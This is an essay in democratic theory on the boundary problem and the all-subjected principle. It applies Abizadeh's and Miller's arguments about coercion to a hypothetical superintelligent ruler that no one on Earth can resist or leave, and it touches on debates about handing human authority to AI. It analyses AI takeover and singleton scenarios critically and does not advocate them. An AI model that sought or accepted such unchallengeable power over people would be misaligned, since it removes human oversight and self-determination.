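# The all-subjected principle under a superintelligent ruler that no one can escape

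## The boundary problem and the case of a ruler with no outside

The boundary problem is the question of who belongs in a demos, the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision. Until fairly recently, democratic theorists wrote much more about how a group should decide than about which people make up the group. Robert Dahl, a political scientist who did much to revive the subject, remarked in 1970 that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected it. One answer to the problem is the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone bound or coerced by a body's decisions should have a say in them. Theorists developed the principle with states in mind, and states have borders, foreigners and emigrants. A superintelligent ruler that enforced rules over the whole Earth would have none of these, and it is unclear whether their absence makes the principle easier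 to apply or removes part of its point.

### Whelan's regress

The problem is clearest in border disputes. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, the philosopher Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum on its union with Britain could be put to voters in Northern Ireland, to voters in the whole United Kingdom, or to an electorate that also includes the Irish Republic. An Irish nationalist who lost in either of the first two electorates would call the result a kind of gerrymander. The nationalist and the unionist may both be sincere democrats, but a vote cannot settle their dispute because they disagree about whose votes should count.

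Frederick Whelan turned this into a general argument in 1983. Suppose a group wants to decide an issue democratically, and the right people to decide it are those it affects. Somebody must first decide who those people are, and that choice may well determine the result. If democracy is the only legitimate way to make binding decisions, this earlier decision needs a vote too. But that vote also needs voters, so a still earlier decision must settle who they are, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that this was a regress "from which no procedural escape is possible", and that democracy cannot constitute the group whose existence it presupposes. His argument was about the people "affected" by a decision, but it applies equally to the people "subject" to it.

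One response is to let every people define itself however it likes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held this view in the 1940s, and Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, recounts Dahl's objection to it. Few people will want a definition of democracy under which Britain was arguably a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when about one adult in twenty could vote, and the American South did nothing undemocratic by shutting Black citizens out of the electorate.

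Arrhenius has a better reply, which questions Whelan's assumption that a prior decision must determine who is affected. Utilitarians think that acts are right when they maximise well-being, but they argue separately for a theory of what well-being is and then look at the facts. A democrat can likewise argue for a principle of inclusion and then find out whom it includes. Song makes the related point that the circle is vicious only if we take democracy to be purely a procedure, since the values behind the procedure, above all equality, give some guidance about who should take part.

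This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the boundary problem a question for argument, and people will go on disagreeing while some official has to draw up the register of voters. Arrhenius adds in a footnote that the regress has an obvious end anyway, "when everybody is included". That would be a drastic remedy for a state, but it looks more like the natural starting point for a ruler of the whole Earth. We would still have to decide whether "everybody" includes, for example, children or people not yet born. And nobody has voted for universal inclusion, which stops the regress only in the sense that it leaves no excluded person to complain.

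### Affected or subjected

Dahl gave both leading principles of inclusion their modern wording. In 1970 he proposed the all-affected principle, that "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government" should have a right to take part in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, note an earlier version in the Codex of Justinian, that what touches all similarly must have the approval of all. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he began to worry about it almost at once. Decisions about schools and zoning affect different people in the same city, so perhaps each needs its own electorate. And a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there ought to vote in American elections because of what those elections did to their country.

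By 1989, in *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl had a different test, a version of the all-subjected principle. The demos should include all adults subject to the association's binding collective decisions, except people who are passing through and people proved to be mentally incapacitated. The rationale is also different. Fung and Gray trace it to Locke and Rousseau, for whom a government needs special justification to command its subjects and back the commands with force. Political rights are part of that justification. On this view, a person can claim a vote because a government gives her orders, however its policies affect her interests.

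The all-affected and all-subjected principles can give different results for a power station near a border. Arrhenius mentions the nuclear plants on the south coast of Sweden, just across the water from Copenhagen. Suppose the Swedish parliament loosens the rules for maintaining them. An accident could ruin the health and home of a woman in Copenhagen, so she should have a say under the all-affected principle. She has no claim under the all-subjected principle, because Swedish maintenance law does not bind her. Fallout may never reach a man in the far north of Sweden, well over a thousand kilometres from the reactors, so perhaps he has no claim under the all-affected principle. He still has one under the all-subjected principle, because he lives under Swedish law, including this statute, and would face its penalties if he took a job at the plant and ignored it.

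Arrhenius thinks the Danes should obviously have a say, and he uses the case to argue against any test that considers only who is legally bound. The case could equally be used against the all-affected principle, since decisions have effects nearly everywhere and it is hard to say where the claims would stop. The preface to Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, gives both principles an "all and only" form, so each is supposed to exclude people as well as include them. It is doubtful that the all-subjected principle excludes many people. Arrhenius spends a week a year in South Africa, where the law binds him during his stay, and he asks whether he should therefore vote there. Robert Goodin, a contributor to Bowman's volume, reports that people who use the principle to defend today's electorates tend to abandon it once they learn how many more voters it would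 add. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh goes furthest, arguing that the demos is in principle unbounded because borders coerce foreigners too. Whom the principle includes depends largely on what "subject" means, and theorists disagree about whether being subject requires a law, a threat or only someone else's power.

### Raz's three conditions

If coercion gives people a claim to a say, it must do something to them that other misfortunes do not. Abizadeh and his main critic, David Miller, both draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to explain this difference. Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes an autonomous person as part author of his or her own life.

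Raz thinks autonomy has three conditions. First, a person must be rational enough to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out. Second, they must have an adequate range of valuable options. Raz describes two people who lack such a range and so aren't leading lives of their own making. One is a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food to live but can decide only trivial things, such as whether to eat now or later. The other is a woman stranded on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night, so that all her choices are momentous because any mistake may kill her.

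The last condition is independence, which means not being subjected to another person's will through coercion or manipulation. The pit and the animal don't violate this condition, because neither subjects anyone to another person's will. Conversely, a rule backed by force may remove one option from someone who has hundreds of good ones left. Her range of options is still adequate, but part of her life is now subject to someone else's will. Much of the dispute between Abizadeh and Miller is about how much this matters when she never wanted the option she lost.

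Under a superintelligent ruler, the conditions diverge unusually sharply. The ruler might cure diseases and spread wealth, leaving nearly everyone with better capacities and more options than they have today. Its effect on independence is harder to judge, because a ruler that suppressed war and murder would free people from many human threats by placing all of them under a threat of its own.

### The supposed case

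*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that far exceeds humans in every capacity, including military and economic ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any challenge to its own supremacy. He defines a sovereign as an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad and possibly very long-range goals, unlike an AI that answers questions or carries out a command and then waits for the next.

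The two ideas are independent. A human world government could be a singleton, and several AI sovereigns might compete with one another. The case considered here combines the two ideas. One superintelligence, called the ruler, makes or enforces rules everywhere on Earth, and nobody can resist it. The case does not specify whether the ruler is kind or how it came to power.

The description also leaves open how much the ruler regulates. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) divides the boundary problem into three variables: the domain (where and to whom decisions apply), the constituency (who is entitled to a place in the deciding body), and the scope (which issues are on the agenda). The supposed case fixes the domain as the whole Earth and everyone on it but leaves the constituency open. Because the scope and the source of the rules can both vary enormously, it helps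 to distinguish three kinds of ruler.

A minimal enforcer prohibits a few things, such as war and mass killing, and leaves everything else to people and their existing governments. They would still decide on taxes, schools, marriage law and immigration. Most people would probably never want to do anything the enforcer forbids.

A full governor's rules and commands shape most of social life. Some people defend a similar arrangement. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a proposal by the essayist Scott Alexander called "God". Under this proposal, people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned (that its aims were the ones they wanted it to have) might ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. In Miller's terms, there would then be no human constituency, because groups of people would decide only what the AI had left to them.

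A deferring ruler enforces whatever a human collective choice procedure decides. It is somewhat closer to Bostrom's command-taking AI than to his sovereign, and it may seem the natural choice for a democrat. It also makes Whelan's regress a practical problem, because somebody must tell the ruler whose choices to count before it can carry out the first decision. If that list were wrong, the ruler would enforce the mistake and no one could resist.

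### No outside and no exit

People who imagine a ruler like this tend to confuse two of its features. The first is that it has no outside, meaning that its enforcement reaches every person and place at a given time. The second is that it has no exit, meaning that no individual subject can end his or her own subjection.

A ruler can have no outside without forbidding exit, and can forbid exit without ruling everyone. A state that sealed its frontier perfectly would allow no exit even though billions of people lived beyond its reach. East Germany after 1961 came fairly close to this for its citizens of working age. Conversely, a ruler could police every person on the planet but credibly promise to release anyone who asks and to leave them alone afterwards on land set aside for the purpose. As long as nobody has asked, the land is empty and the ruler patrols it like everywhere else. Every subject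 then has an exit, but there is no outside until the first person leaves.

The two features also seem to matter in different ways. If the all-subjected principle makes a person's claim depend on whom the ruler binds, the absence of an outside looks directly relevant to who belongs to the demos. It is less clear that exit affects membership, since people who could leave a state but choose to stay normally keep their votes. But many theories of legitimate government treat the freedom to leave as a protection or a sign of consent, so people who have lost it may have a stronger complaint against whoever rules them. Being able to move between communities under the same ruler (internal exit) might replace some of what people lost when they could no longer leave its power altogether (external exit).

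Until recently, all this would have been a thought experiment. On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, and wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" to efficiency or security. The argument has continued into December. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) disputes the denial, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies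 know a handover is unwelcome and have no better plan.

Teslo had complained earlier in November that it was hard to see where the consent of most of humanity came into such a regime. The complaint raises two questions. The first is who must be counted when a single power binds everyone and nobody can leave. The second is whether the ruler, or whoever builds it, owes the people who count a justification they could accept, a vote, or actual control over what it does.

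## Abizadeh's argument from border coercion to an unbounded demos

*Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) argues that anyone who thinks a government must answer to the people it coerces at home has to say the same about the people it coerces at the border, so foreigners should have a say in border policy too. Most democrats assume instead that the citizens of a state may decide among themselves whom to let in, and the political theorist Michael Walzer thought that this power belonged to the deepest meaning of self-determination. Abizadeh argues that this position is inconsistent with democrats' own principles. He does not defend democracy itself in the paper or rely on a human right to move freely. Most of his reasoning also applies to a ruler of the whole Earth.

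### The premises

Abizadeh starts from independence, the last of Raz's three conditions of autonomy. He argues that coercion always invades it, even when the person still has her mental capacities and enough options. Following the philosopher Michael Blake, he therefore adopts what he calls the autonomy principle, which requires a state either to give up a coercive practice or to justify it in a way that respects the autonomy of the people under it.

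In Abizadeh's terms, liberals and democrats disagree about what such a justification involves. Liberals ask whether the state could justify the practice to each person as free and equal. Democrats want those people to actually take part, as free and equal, in the political processes that settle how the state uses its power. An enlightened autocrat's laws might therefore meet the liberal standard but lack democratic legitimacy.

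The argument itself is short:

1. Whoever exercises coercive political power owes a democratic justification to all the people over whom they exercise it.
2. A state's border controls exercise coercive power over nonmembers as well as members.
3. So the state owes a democratic justification of its border controls to nonmembers as well as members.

Abizadeh remarks that the all-affected principle would have made his case easier. He does not rely on it because coercion, a narrower ground, is enough to support his argument.

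Abizadeh expects most objections to concern the word "all" in the first premise. He takes it to mean all persons, a reading he calls the unbounded demos thesis. A defender of national self-determination would take it to mean all citizens, and then the conclusion would not follow, no matter how harshly border guards treat foreigners.

Abizadeh calls the demos unbounded because he denies his opponents' claim that a demos must by its nature leave some people out. In a note, he states the general principle that power must be justified to "the demos over whom it is exercised". A speed limit that binds only people driving in Sweden must therefore be justified to those people. A woman in Chile has no claim to a say in it because it does not bind her, not because she is a foreigner. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further and treats the self-determination of each separate people as derived from that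 of a "global demos". On that stronger view, she would have a say in whether Sweden may set its own speed limits, but not in what they are. Both versions have the same implication for borders, because Abizadeh thinks border laws address everyone.

### Why the demos might have no built-in boundary

Abizadeh supports the thesis by arguing that the alternative is incoherent, beginning with Whelan's regress. People who think the demos is inherently bounded end up holding two conflicting claims. They say that political power is legitimate only if it reflects the will of the people, but also that the political act of deciding who the people are is legitimate, even though it could never have reflected the people's will.

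The regress is a problem for anyone who thinks participation is the only source of legitimacy, but less so for someone who accepts existing boundaries for another reason. James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, points out that monarchs and imperial conquerors drew most modern borders, and that democracy came later, to make an existing power answer to the people it already coerced. He admits that this leaves us with some borders of racist or imperialist origin. Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, draws on Bernard Williams's realism to argue that a state settles its legitimacy with its own citizens. The regress therefore removes one defence of a bounded demos but doesn't show that the demos is unbounded.

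Abizadeh's other argument, which he calls the externality problem, is better. He argues that drawing a civic border, the line between members and nonmembers, exercises power over the people on both sides and also takes away the outsiders' standing to object. Democrats are supposed to justify power to the people they exercise it over. They cannot do that here, because the power consists in removing some of those people from the group owed a justification. This is true whether a king drew the border in the eighteenth century or voters approved it last year.

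The argument is weak where it moves from coercion to power in general. Icelandic law classes nearly everyone in Peru as a foreigner, but that alone hardly coerces them, just as a chess club hardly coerces the people it has not admitted. Force is involved when an official turns a Peruvian woman away at the airport because she is not a citizen. Abizadeh does say that the externality problem carries over to territorial borders where citizenship is the test for entry, and he reminds readers of the police dogs, electric wires and detention behind modern border controls. But then, as an argument about coercion, the externality problem is only as strong as his claim that border controls coerce outsiders in general.

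Abizadeh traces both difficulties to the assumption that the people exist as a body before politics. This assumption is attractive because, if might does not make right, power must get its authority from something earlier than itself, and if that something is a will, somebody must already exist to have it. Abizadeh would drop the assumption and say that power is legitimate when the people subject to it can justify it to one another as free and equal. *On the Demos and its Kin* (Abizadeh 2012) extends the diagnosis to nationalists, who hope that a shared culture will determine in advance who belongs to the people. Abizadeh argues that culture cannot set this boundary without help from politics, and that nationalists who want a firm boundary end up falling back on ethnicity.

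### Being subject to coercion

In an appendix, Abizadeh distinguishes between actually coercing someone and subjecting them to coercion. A state actually coerces someone when it helps to stop her from doing something she would otherwise probably have done. A murder law actually coerces a man who would have killed his business partner but for the fear of prison. Everyone else in the country is subject to coercion by the same law, including people who would never kill anybody and the murderer who went ahead regardless. Similarly, a farmer in Zambia who has never thought of moving to the United States is subject to coercion by American border law, although it does not actually coerce him. Abizadeh thinks being subject to coercion is enough to trigger the demand for justification.

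A state can subject people to coercion through force or through threats. It does so through force if its agents use force on someone, or if they have the authority and the ability to use it should she attempt some forbidden act. A prisoner who has no wish to leave is still subject to coercion, and so is one who breaks the locks and fights his way past the guards.

Abizadeh defines threats more elaborately, adapting conditions from Raz and from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Let P be the one who makes the threat, Q the person who receives it, A the forbidden act and X the threatened outcome. P's threat subjects Q to coercion only if:

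1. P communicates to Q an intention to bring about X if Q does A.
2. Q believes that doing A and suffering X would be worse for her than not doing A and avoiding X, so that X gives her a reason not to do A.
3. P threatens X because P believes that it gives Q a reason not to do A.
4. Q believes that P is able to bring about X and intends to do so if she does A.

The threat actually coerces Q only if, in addition:

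5. Q refrains from A.
6. Q refrains at least partly in order to escape X.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A woman who tells her brother that she will stop lending him her car if he smokes in it may meet all four, but few people would call that coercion. So Abizadeh adds two more. Condition N is that the threat invades Q's autonomy, which he takes to be true of every coercive threat. Condition S is that X involves physical force against Q. Conditions 1 to 4, N and S are together supposed to be sufficient for coercion. In a note, he says he would defend two alternatives to S: that X leaves Q without an adequate range of valuable options, or that X removes an option fundamental to her projects or plan of life.

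Under condition S, a threat of physical force against Q that meets conditions 1 to 4 subjects Q to coercion. Under condition N, subjecting Q to coercion invades Q's autonomy. He concludes that every such threat invades Q's autonomy, whatever Q wants to do.

The derivation is valid but assumes too much. Abizadeh had said in words that S suffices in combination with N, but his symbolic version leaves N out of the "if" part of S. If we put it back, the conclusion no longer follows. A sceptic who thinks that some threats of force leave autonomy intact will reject S as Abizadeh writes it. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, a reply to Miller, Abizadeh (2010) concedes that the original wording was misleading. He should have said that one must show that threats of force invade autonomy before counting them as coercive. He also weakens the claim a little by saying that such threats "presumptively"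 invade autonomy, which leaves open that a law might not do so in the end if the people under it had justified it democratically.

The support for the claim is therefore mostly an example. A slave has an enlightened master who leaves her an adequate range of valuable options. She likes his protection and does not want to leave, but he threatens to have her beaten if she ever tries to escape. The threat does not actually coerce her, since she would stay anyway, and her options are still adequate. Most people will still feel that she lives under another person's will. Abizadeh explains this by arguing that the master threatens to use her body for purposes that are not her own.

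In his 2010 reply, Abizadeh changes the slave to a "happy servant" and adds Isaiah Berlin's point that if only obstacles to what we want could make us less free, we could free ourselves by wanting less. He also notes that independence is close to the republican idea of freedom as the absence of domination, according to which a power that could interfere at will makes people unfree even if it never does. The example is persuasive about slaves and servants, who are already in a master's power, but it is less clear how far it applies to people on the other side of the world.

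Abizadeh applies the definitions to four groups of Mexicans and Zambians. In his view, American border law subjects all four to coercion.

| Group | Conditions for threats that hold | Actually coerced? |
|---|---|---|
| People whom border agents stop by force | None needed, because the agents use force itself | Yes |
| People who stay away for fear of the penalty | 1 to 6 | Yes |
| People who cross illegally | 1 to 4 | No |
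| People who never meant to go | 1 to 5 | No |

The last row is too generous as it stands. Many people who never meant to go to the United States have also never heard of its border law, so the United States has communicated nothing to them and they have no beliefs about what it would do. Abizadeh can still count them as subject to coercion, because a state can authorise force without communicating that it has done so. He wrote in 2010 that even a secret directive subjects a person to coercion if it authorises standing forces to use force against her.

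James accepts that the servant is subject to her master's coercion, but he imagines a second master nearby who has his own servant and would drive her away if she came to him. It seems odd to say that this second master was coercing her before she set out. Similarly, James cycles past a maximum-security prison and does not think he is subject to its guards, though they would certainly use force if he tried to get in uninvited. On his view, a coercive law needs to be justified only to people within its reach, and American border law reaches a Zambian only once she takes steps to come.

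Abizadeh had dealt with a related worry. He wrote that a Nigerian law against gay sex does not threaten a gay man in America, because it does not forbid anything the man does there. A border law does address him, since it forbids outsiders to enter. A few other laws work similarly, such as a 1993 Belgian statute that gave Belgian courts jurisdiction over atrocities committed abroad by non-Belgians. This explains whom a border law addresses, but James's complaint is about where the state can enforce it, and the two disagree about that. Anyone convinced by the prison example will think that Abizadeh's second premise is false of most foreigners.

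### A standard that allows borders and unequal shares

Abizadeh calls the unbounded demos a regulative principle, meaning a standard for judging how far existing institutions fall short of full legitimacy. He does not conclude from his two premises that eight billion people should vote on Danish visa rules, and he grants that no global demos exists today as a people with institutions and an awareness of itself. Campaigners for women's suffrage could similarly argue that a polity which coerced women without letting them vote failed by democratic standards, even if no electorate of men and women yet existed.

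The thesis also allows for borders, such as the one between Ontario and Manitoba, which is open and under joint federal control. Abizadeh thinks there are good reasons for dividing the world into separate polities. A state could even control its own border alone, so long as institutions in which foreigners also took part had delegated that power to it. No state can currently claim such a delegation. The United Nations recognises border control as each state's own business, but Abizadeh does not count this as democratic delegation because it does not meet his conditions of participation and equality.

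People can also be entitled to different amounts of say. Every foreigner subject to border coercion has lost some independence and so should have some say, but how much depends on Raz's condition that people have an adequate range of options. Foreigners who would gain little from entry would have the weakest rights of participation. Those who could make good use of entry would have stronger rights, and those who need it to have an adequate range of options would have stronger rights still. Citizens might have the strongest. Abizadeh denies that this brings back the all-affected principle, because interests only affect how much say people have if they are already subject to coercion.

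Graded shares weaken one of James's objections. He asks why Côte d'Ivoire should let French people looking for cheap beach houses help make its border law. On Abizadeh's scheme their share could be very small, though James would presumably still find it too large. Song raises a harder problem. Even if the final shares are unequal, everyone subject to the law seems to have an equal "meta-right" to a say in setting them. Setting the shares would then require its own worldwide procedure, and Song doubts that a demos that large could sustain the solidarity and political equality that democracy depends on.

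### The same argument for a ruler of the whole Earth

The argument is simpler when the ruler replaces the state, because it no longer needs the premise about borders, which was the most doubtful part of the original. Whoever exercises coercive power owes a democratic justification to all the people subject to that power. The ruler exercises such power over everyone, so the ruler, or whoever controls it, owes everyone a justification.

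This is true even of a minimal enforcer. If it forbids starting wars and killing people on pain of physical force, then a retired teacher in Montevideo who knows this meets conditions 1 to 5 and condition S, even if she has never wanted to do either, just like the Zambians who never meant to emigrate. A full governor might also coerce her in other ways, such as by removing options her plans depended on.

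James's objections do not apply to a ruler no one can escape. His examples of a second master and of someone cycling past a prison have no counterpart when there is only one ruler and everyone is already under its power. He also proposes a narrower first premise, on which a state owes a democratic say only to people whom it coerces indefinitely and who have not autonomously put themselves under its power. He uses this to distinguish residents from tourists. An inescapable ruler would coerce everyone indefinitely, and people born under it would never have chosen it, so the narrower premise would entitle all of them to a democratic say.

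The new version depends on the ruler being an agent, because conditions 1 and 3 refer to P's intentions and beliefs, and independence is freedom from the will of another. If a superintelligence had no will, its subjects would be a little like the woman on Raz's island, who is in terrible danger from an animal but not subjected to anybody. The demand for justification would then fall on the people who built the system or gave it its orders, if they were still alive. But it seems reasonable to treat the system supposed here as an agent, since it makes rules and plans how to enforce them.

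It also depends on what "all" means. Some theorists think that a demos must have outsiders, in which case a ruler of everyone could never answer to everyone. Rainer Bauböck holds that democracy presupposes a world of several bounded polities. *The circumstances and context of bounded democracy. Some qualms* (Pellegrino 2018) reconstructs his reasoning. People need democracy because they disagree. Territorial borders put people who disagree under one government, whereas polities based on religion or ideology would each contain less disagreement. So democracy needs territorial borders. Pellegrino rejects the first step, partly because some ancient Greek city-states were democracies, or close to it, even though the city-states were fairly homogeneous. But even if Bauböck is right about how humanity should be divided, his argument gives no reason to think that an undivided humanity would agree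 too much to need democracy.

Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, argues that a group can have an identity without another group to contrast itself with. He says that those who disagree commit a fallacy of composition. A person may need other people to develop a sense of self, but it does not follow that a group needs other groups, since its members have one another. He allows that a shared global identity may face many obstacles, and denies only that it is impossible in principle.

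A more practical challenge comes from people who want the ruler to answer to one nation. Suppose that laboratories in one country built a deferring ruler to enforce worldwide whatever that country's parliament enacts, and that every adult citizen there can vote. The citizens might well call this democracy. They might add that they paid for the system and are entitled to govern themselves with it.

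A nurse in Lagos lives under every one of those statutes and has no vote. The ruler can enforce them everywhere, but the country's civic border leaves her out of the demos, and no territorial border corresponds to it. This is the externality problem again, without its earlier weakness. Icelandic citizenship law did not by itself coerce anybody in Peru, so Abizadeh needed the official at the airport to make the connection. The nurse's case needs no such link, because the people who exclude her from the electorate also decide what force the ruler may use against her.

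Nearly the whole dispute now depends on the tacit premise. If "all" means all members, the ruler owes a justification to only one country and the argument goes no further. But that reading has lost much of its appeal. When Walzer defended a people's right to control its own borders, he could at least say that the people was deciding about its own common life. Abizadeh replied that this takes for granted which collective "self" is entitled to decide. His reply is much stronger here, since the parliament would also be deciding how the nurse lives. His comparison with votes for women also fits her better than it fits a foreigner at a border, who has her own government and faces only one part of another state's law.

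Rodin's view that a state's legitimacy is a matter for its own citizens is hard to apply to this case, because someone has to decide who the ruler's citizens are. If the ruler's makers can decide, then any autocrat could become legitimate by giving citizenship only to his supporters while still ruling everyone else.

The country might instead seek permission through a treaty in which other governments accept its parliament's authority over the ruler. Abizadeh's remark about the United Nations applies here too. Governments, some of them dictatorships, can sign such a treaty without the nurse or anyone like her having taken part as an equal. His theory would allow the arrangement if a worldwide process that included her had approved it. He does not require that people be able to take back a power they have delegated. That matters less for control over one state's border than for control over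 a ruler nobody could resist. If the world gave a single parliament authority over such a ruler, those left without a vote could not undo the decision unless the ruler's design allowed them to.

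## Miller's replies: coercion, prevention and an adequate range of options

The case so far for giving everyone a say over the ruler has depended on the idea that whoever threatens people with force owes them a democratic justification. David Miller rejects this idea in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (Miller 2010), a reply to Abizadeh's border argument that *Political Theory* published with Abizadeh's rejoinder. Miller grants that border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom but denies that this entitles foreigners to a democratic say. He argues that the controls prevent people from doing something without coercing them, and that prevention need not undermine anyone's autonomy. If he is right, a ruler could threaten all of humanity with force and still owe hardly anybody a vote, as long as it left people enough other options.

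Miller's model of coercion is a mugger who threatens to stab a woman unless she hands over her cash. *The Debate of Immigration* (Nguyen 2014) quotes his definition, on which the coercer "forces Q to undertake some relatively specific course of action" by announcing that something bad will happen otherwise. Someone who only prevents Q from acting rules out one thing and leaves her to decide what to do instead. The difference is one of degree, and prevention comes closer to coercion as it rules out more alternatives. Miller also accepts that a prohibition undermines a person's autonomy if it leaves her without an adequate range of options, and that she can then demand a democratic justification after all.

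Miller imagines a state surrounded by a barrier that nobody can cross without an official's permission. Migrants arrive, find their way blocked and have to go somewhere else. Miller does not think the state has coerced them. He accepts that officials who handcuff a man and put him on a plane are coercing him, but he regards this as a coercive way of enforcing exclusion and does not think exclusion itself is coercive.

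Miller also argues that some coercion is merely hypothetical. We would all face force if we did certain things, but most of these are things we would never dream of doing, and Miller thinks such threats have no bearing on our autonomy. This argument does not depend on the difference between coercion and prevention. Suppose a Tunisian mechanic has spent years trying to get to France. He badly wants to do what French law forbids, so Miller can say only that the law leaves him other options. His sister faces the same legal threat but has never wanted to leave Tunis, so in her case Miller can add that the coercion is hypothetical. Nguyen objects that two states with identical border laws would then differ in whether they coerced foreigners, simply because foreigners wanted to enter only one of them. Miller could probably accept this, since it is not absurd to think that a law needs less justification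 if it frustrates nobody.

### A restaurant, an island and a house

In one of Miller's examples, Peter wants to have dinner with Jane and suggests a Thai restaurant. Jane says she will go anywhere but there. She has ruled out the evening he had in mind, but he would have to be very thin-skinned to say he had lost his independence. So ruling out one course of action does not always subject a person to someone else's will.

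Abizadeh agrees about Peter but thinks the example leaves out force, which is why people worry about state coercion. If Jane instead credibly threatened to kill Peter or lock him up for eating at the Thai restaurant, the town would still have as many other restaurants, so his range of options would be just as adequate. Miller's account implies that she would not have coerced him in any way that affects his autonomy, which is very hard to believe.

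Hidalgo gives a similar case in *Freedom, Immigration, and Adequate Options* to argue against Miller's view that people can legitimately demand only "an adequate range of options to choose between". Bradley is healthy, has substantial savings and has received several job offers. He most wants to work at a firm where his friends work, but a man called Ron stands beside the building with a gun and threatens to use force unless Bradley turns back. Ron clearly wrongs Bradley, even though Bradley has plenty of other options. Hidalgo allows that there might be moral differences between Ron and a state.

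Both examples show that we cannot tell whether a threat wrongs someone just by looking at the options they have left. They give much weaker support to the claim that the person should have a vote. Peter needs Jane to stop threatening him, and nobody thinks that Bradley should share in deciding where Ron points the gun. A claim to take part in the decision makes sense only for threats that ought to continue in some form, as the threats in a murder law presumably should. Abizadeh can accept this, because his autonomy principle lets a coercer either stop the practice or justify it. He also has some support from Raz, who wrote that "all coercive interventions invade autonomy" but thought that they did not insult people's autonomy in a liberal state that guaranteed them adequate political rights.

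Miller's next example does involve force. A Scottish landowner threatens to have anyone who sets foot on his remote island shot. Hardly anyone wants to go there, and it seems odd to say that the landowner has invaded the autonomy of a dentist in Osaka. Abizadeh first reads this as the claim that a threat cannot affect people who have no interest in the forbidden act. He answers with the happy servant, who does not want to leave her master but is still under his power. Miller might reply that the servant could easily change her mind, whereas the dentist almost certainly never will. Abizadeh answers that he is no more likely to develop an interest in murder than in landing on the island. Yet Canadian law threatens him with life imprisonment for murder, and he thinks this threat needs to be democratically justified to him.

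The comparison is clever, but the murder law is one of thousands of laws through which the same state governs Abizadeh's life, and it protects him as well as threatening him. The landowner does nothing else to the dentist. So one could think that Abizadeh should have a say in the murder law because he lives under Canadian law as a whole, and that the dentist has no such claim against the landowner. Miller later took a similar view.

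In the last example, an obnoxious neighbour keeps trying to get into Miller's house. Miller keeps the door shut and eventually calls the police, who remove him. The removal is coercive, but Miller denies that he coerced his neighbour by refusing to let him in, since "every other option but this one remained open to him". He concludes that people do not necessarily have a right to be included in an institution that prevents them from doing something.

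Abizadeh replies that Miller has confused applying a law with making one. In Canada, sections 40 and 41 of the Criminal Code permit people to use force to keep intruders out of their homes, and the democratic question is how those sections became law. A householder does not have to debate with the neighbour before relying on them, but the neighbour should have had the same right as the householder to take part in making them. Nguyen thinks this misses Miller's point, because privacy may be all the justification that the householder needs. But privacy alone does not settle how much force a householder may use, or whether a tenant who is behind with the rent counts as an intruder. Somebody has to decide these things, and the neighbour is subject to the decision.

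### Hayek and the murder law

More generally, Abizadeh complains that Miller has repeated a mistake made by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek held that general and predictable laws do not coerce people who can avoid situations where the state would use force against them. He thought that tax law does coerce people, because nobody can avoid taxes, but that the law against murder does not, because anyone can avoid punishment by not murdering. His libertarian colleagues were appalled. One of them, Ronald Hamowy, pointed out that if a gunman threatened to kill a man for buying from one particular seller, Hayek would have to say that the man was not coerced so long as he could shop elsewhere.

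Abizadeh argues that Hayek and Miller both confuse a threat with the force that would carry it out. A shopper who gives in to the gunman avoids the bullet, but he has still been threatened, and the threat has worked as the gunman intended. Abizadeh then quotes Miller's own *Market, State and Community* (1989), which criticised Hayek for the same confusion. Miller wrote that people who know about a rule can avoid the penalty, but the rule may still have coerced them, and the most straightforward evidence is that the threat altered their behaviour. He was discussing rules of the form "don't do X", so in 1989 he evidently thought that a prohibition could coerce.

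The quotation poses a difficulty for Miller's distinction between coercion and prevention, but not for his argument about hypothetical coercion, because a threat does not alter the behaviour of people who would never have done what it forbids. Miller could consistently say that a murder law coerces a man who would otherwise have killed his business partner, but not people who would never have killed anyone.

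Even then, Miller would face a more serious difficulty. If prohibitions need no democratic justification when they leave people enough options, most criminal law and much property law are exempt. Abizadeh suspects that the exemption might cover most of a state's laws. An elected parliament would still have to decide on taxes, jury service and conscription, but a hereditary council could write the laws on theft, assault and trespass, and the people living under them would have no democratic complaint. Abizadeh calls this a "straightforward abandonment of democratic theory", and says in a note that he has trouble believing Miller means it.

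### Subjection that shapes a life

Miller took a somewhat different line ten years later in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, which Bowman reprints. There he replies to Goodin, who had pointed out that some state laws against terrorism and drug trafficking apply to anyone anywhere. Goodin inferred that the all-subjected principle would give votes to many foreigners. Miller answers that few people outside America will have known, before they read Goodin, that they could face American charges for things they might hypothetically do. In his view, people have a claim to political inclusion when their subjection "actually shapes a person's life", by opening up and protecting some options while closing off others. The standard case is someone who must obey a large body of laws or face coercion. She risks domination, and being able to speak and vote gives her some protection against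 it.

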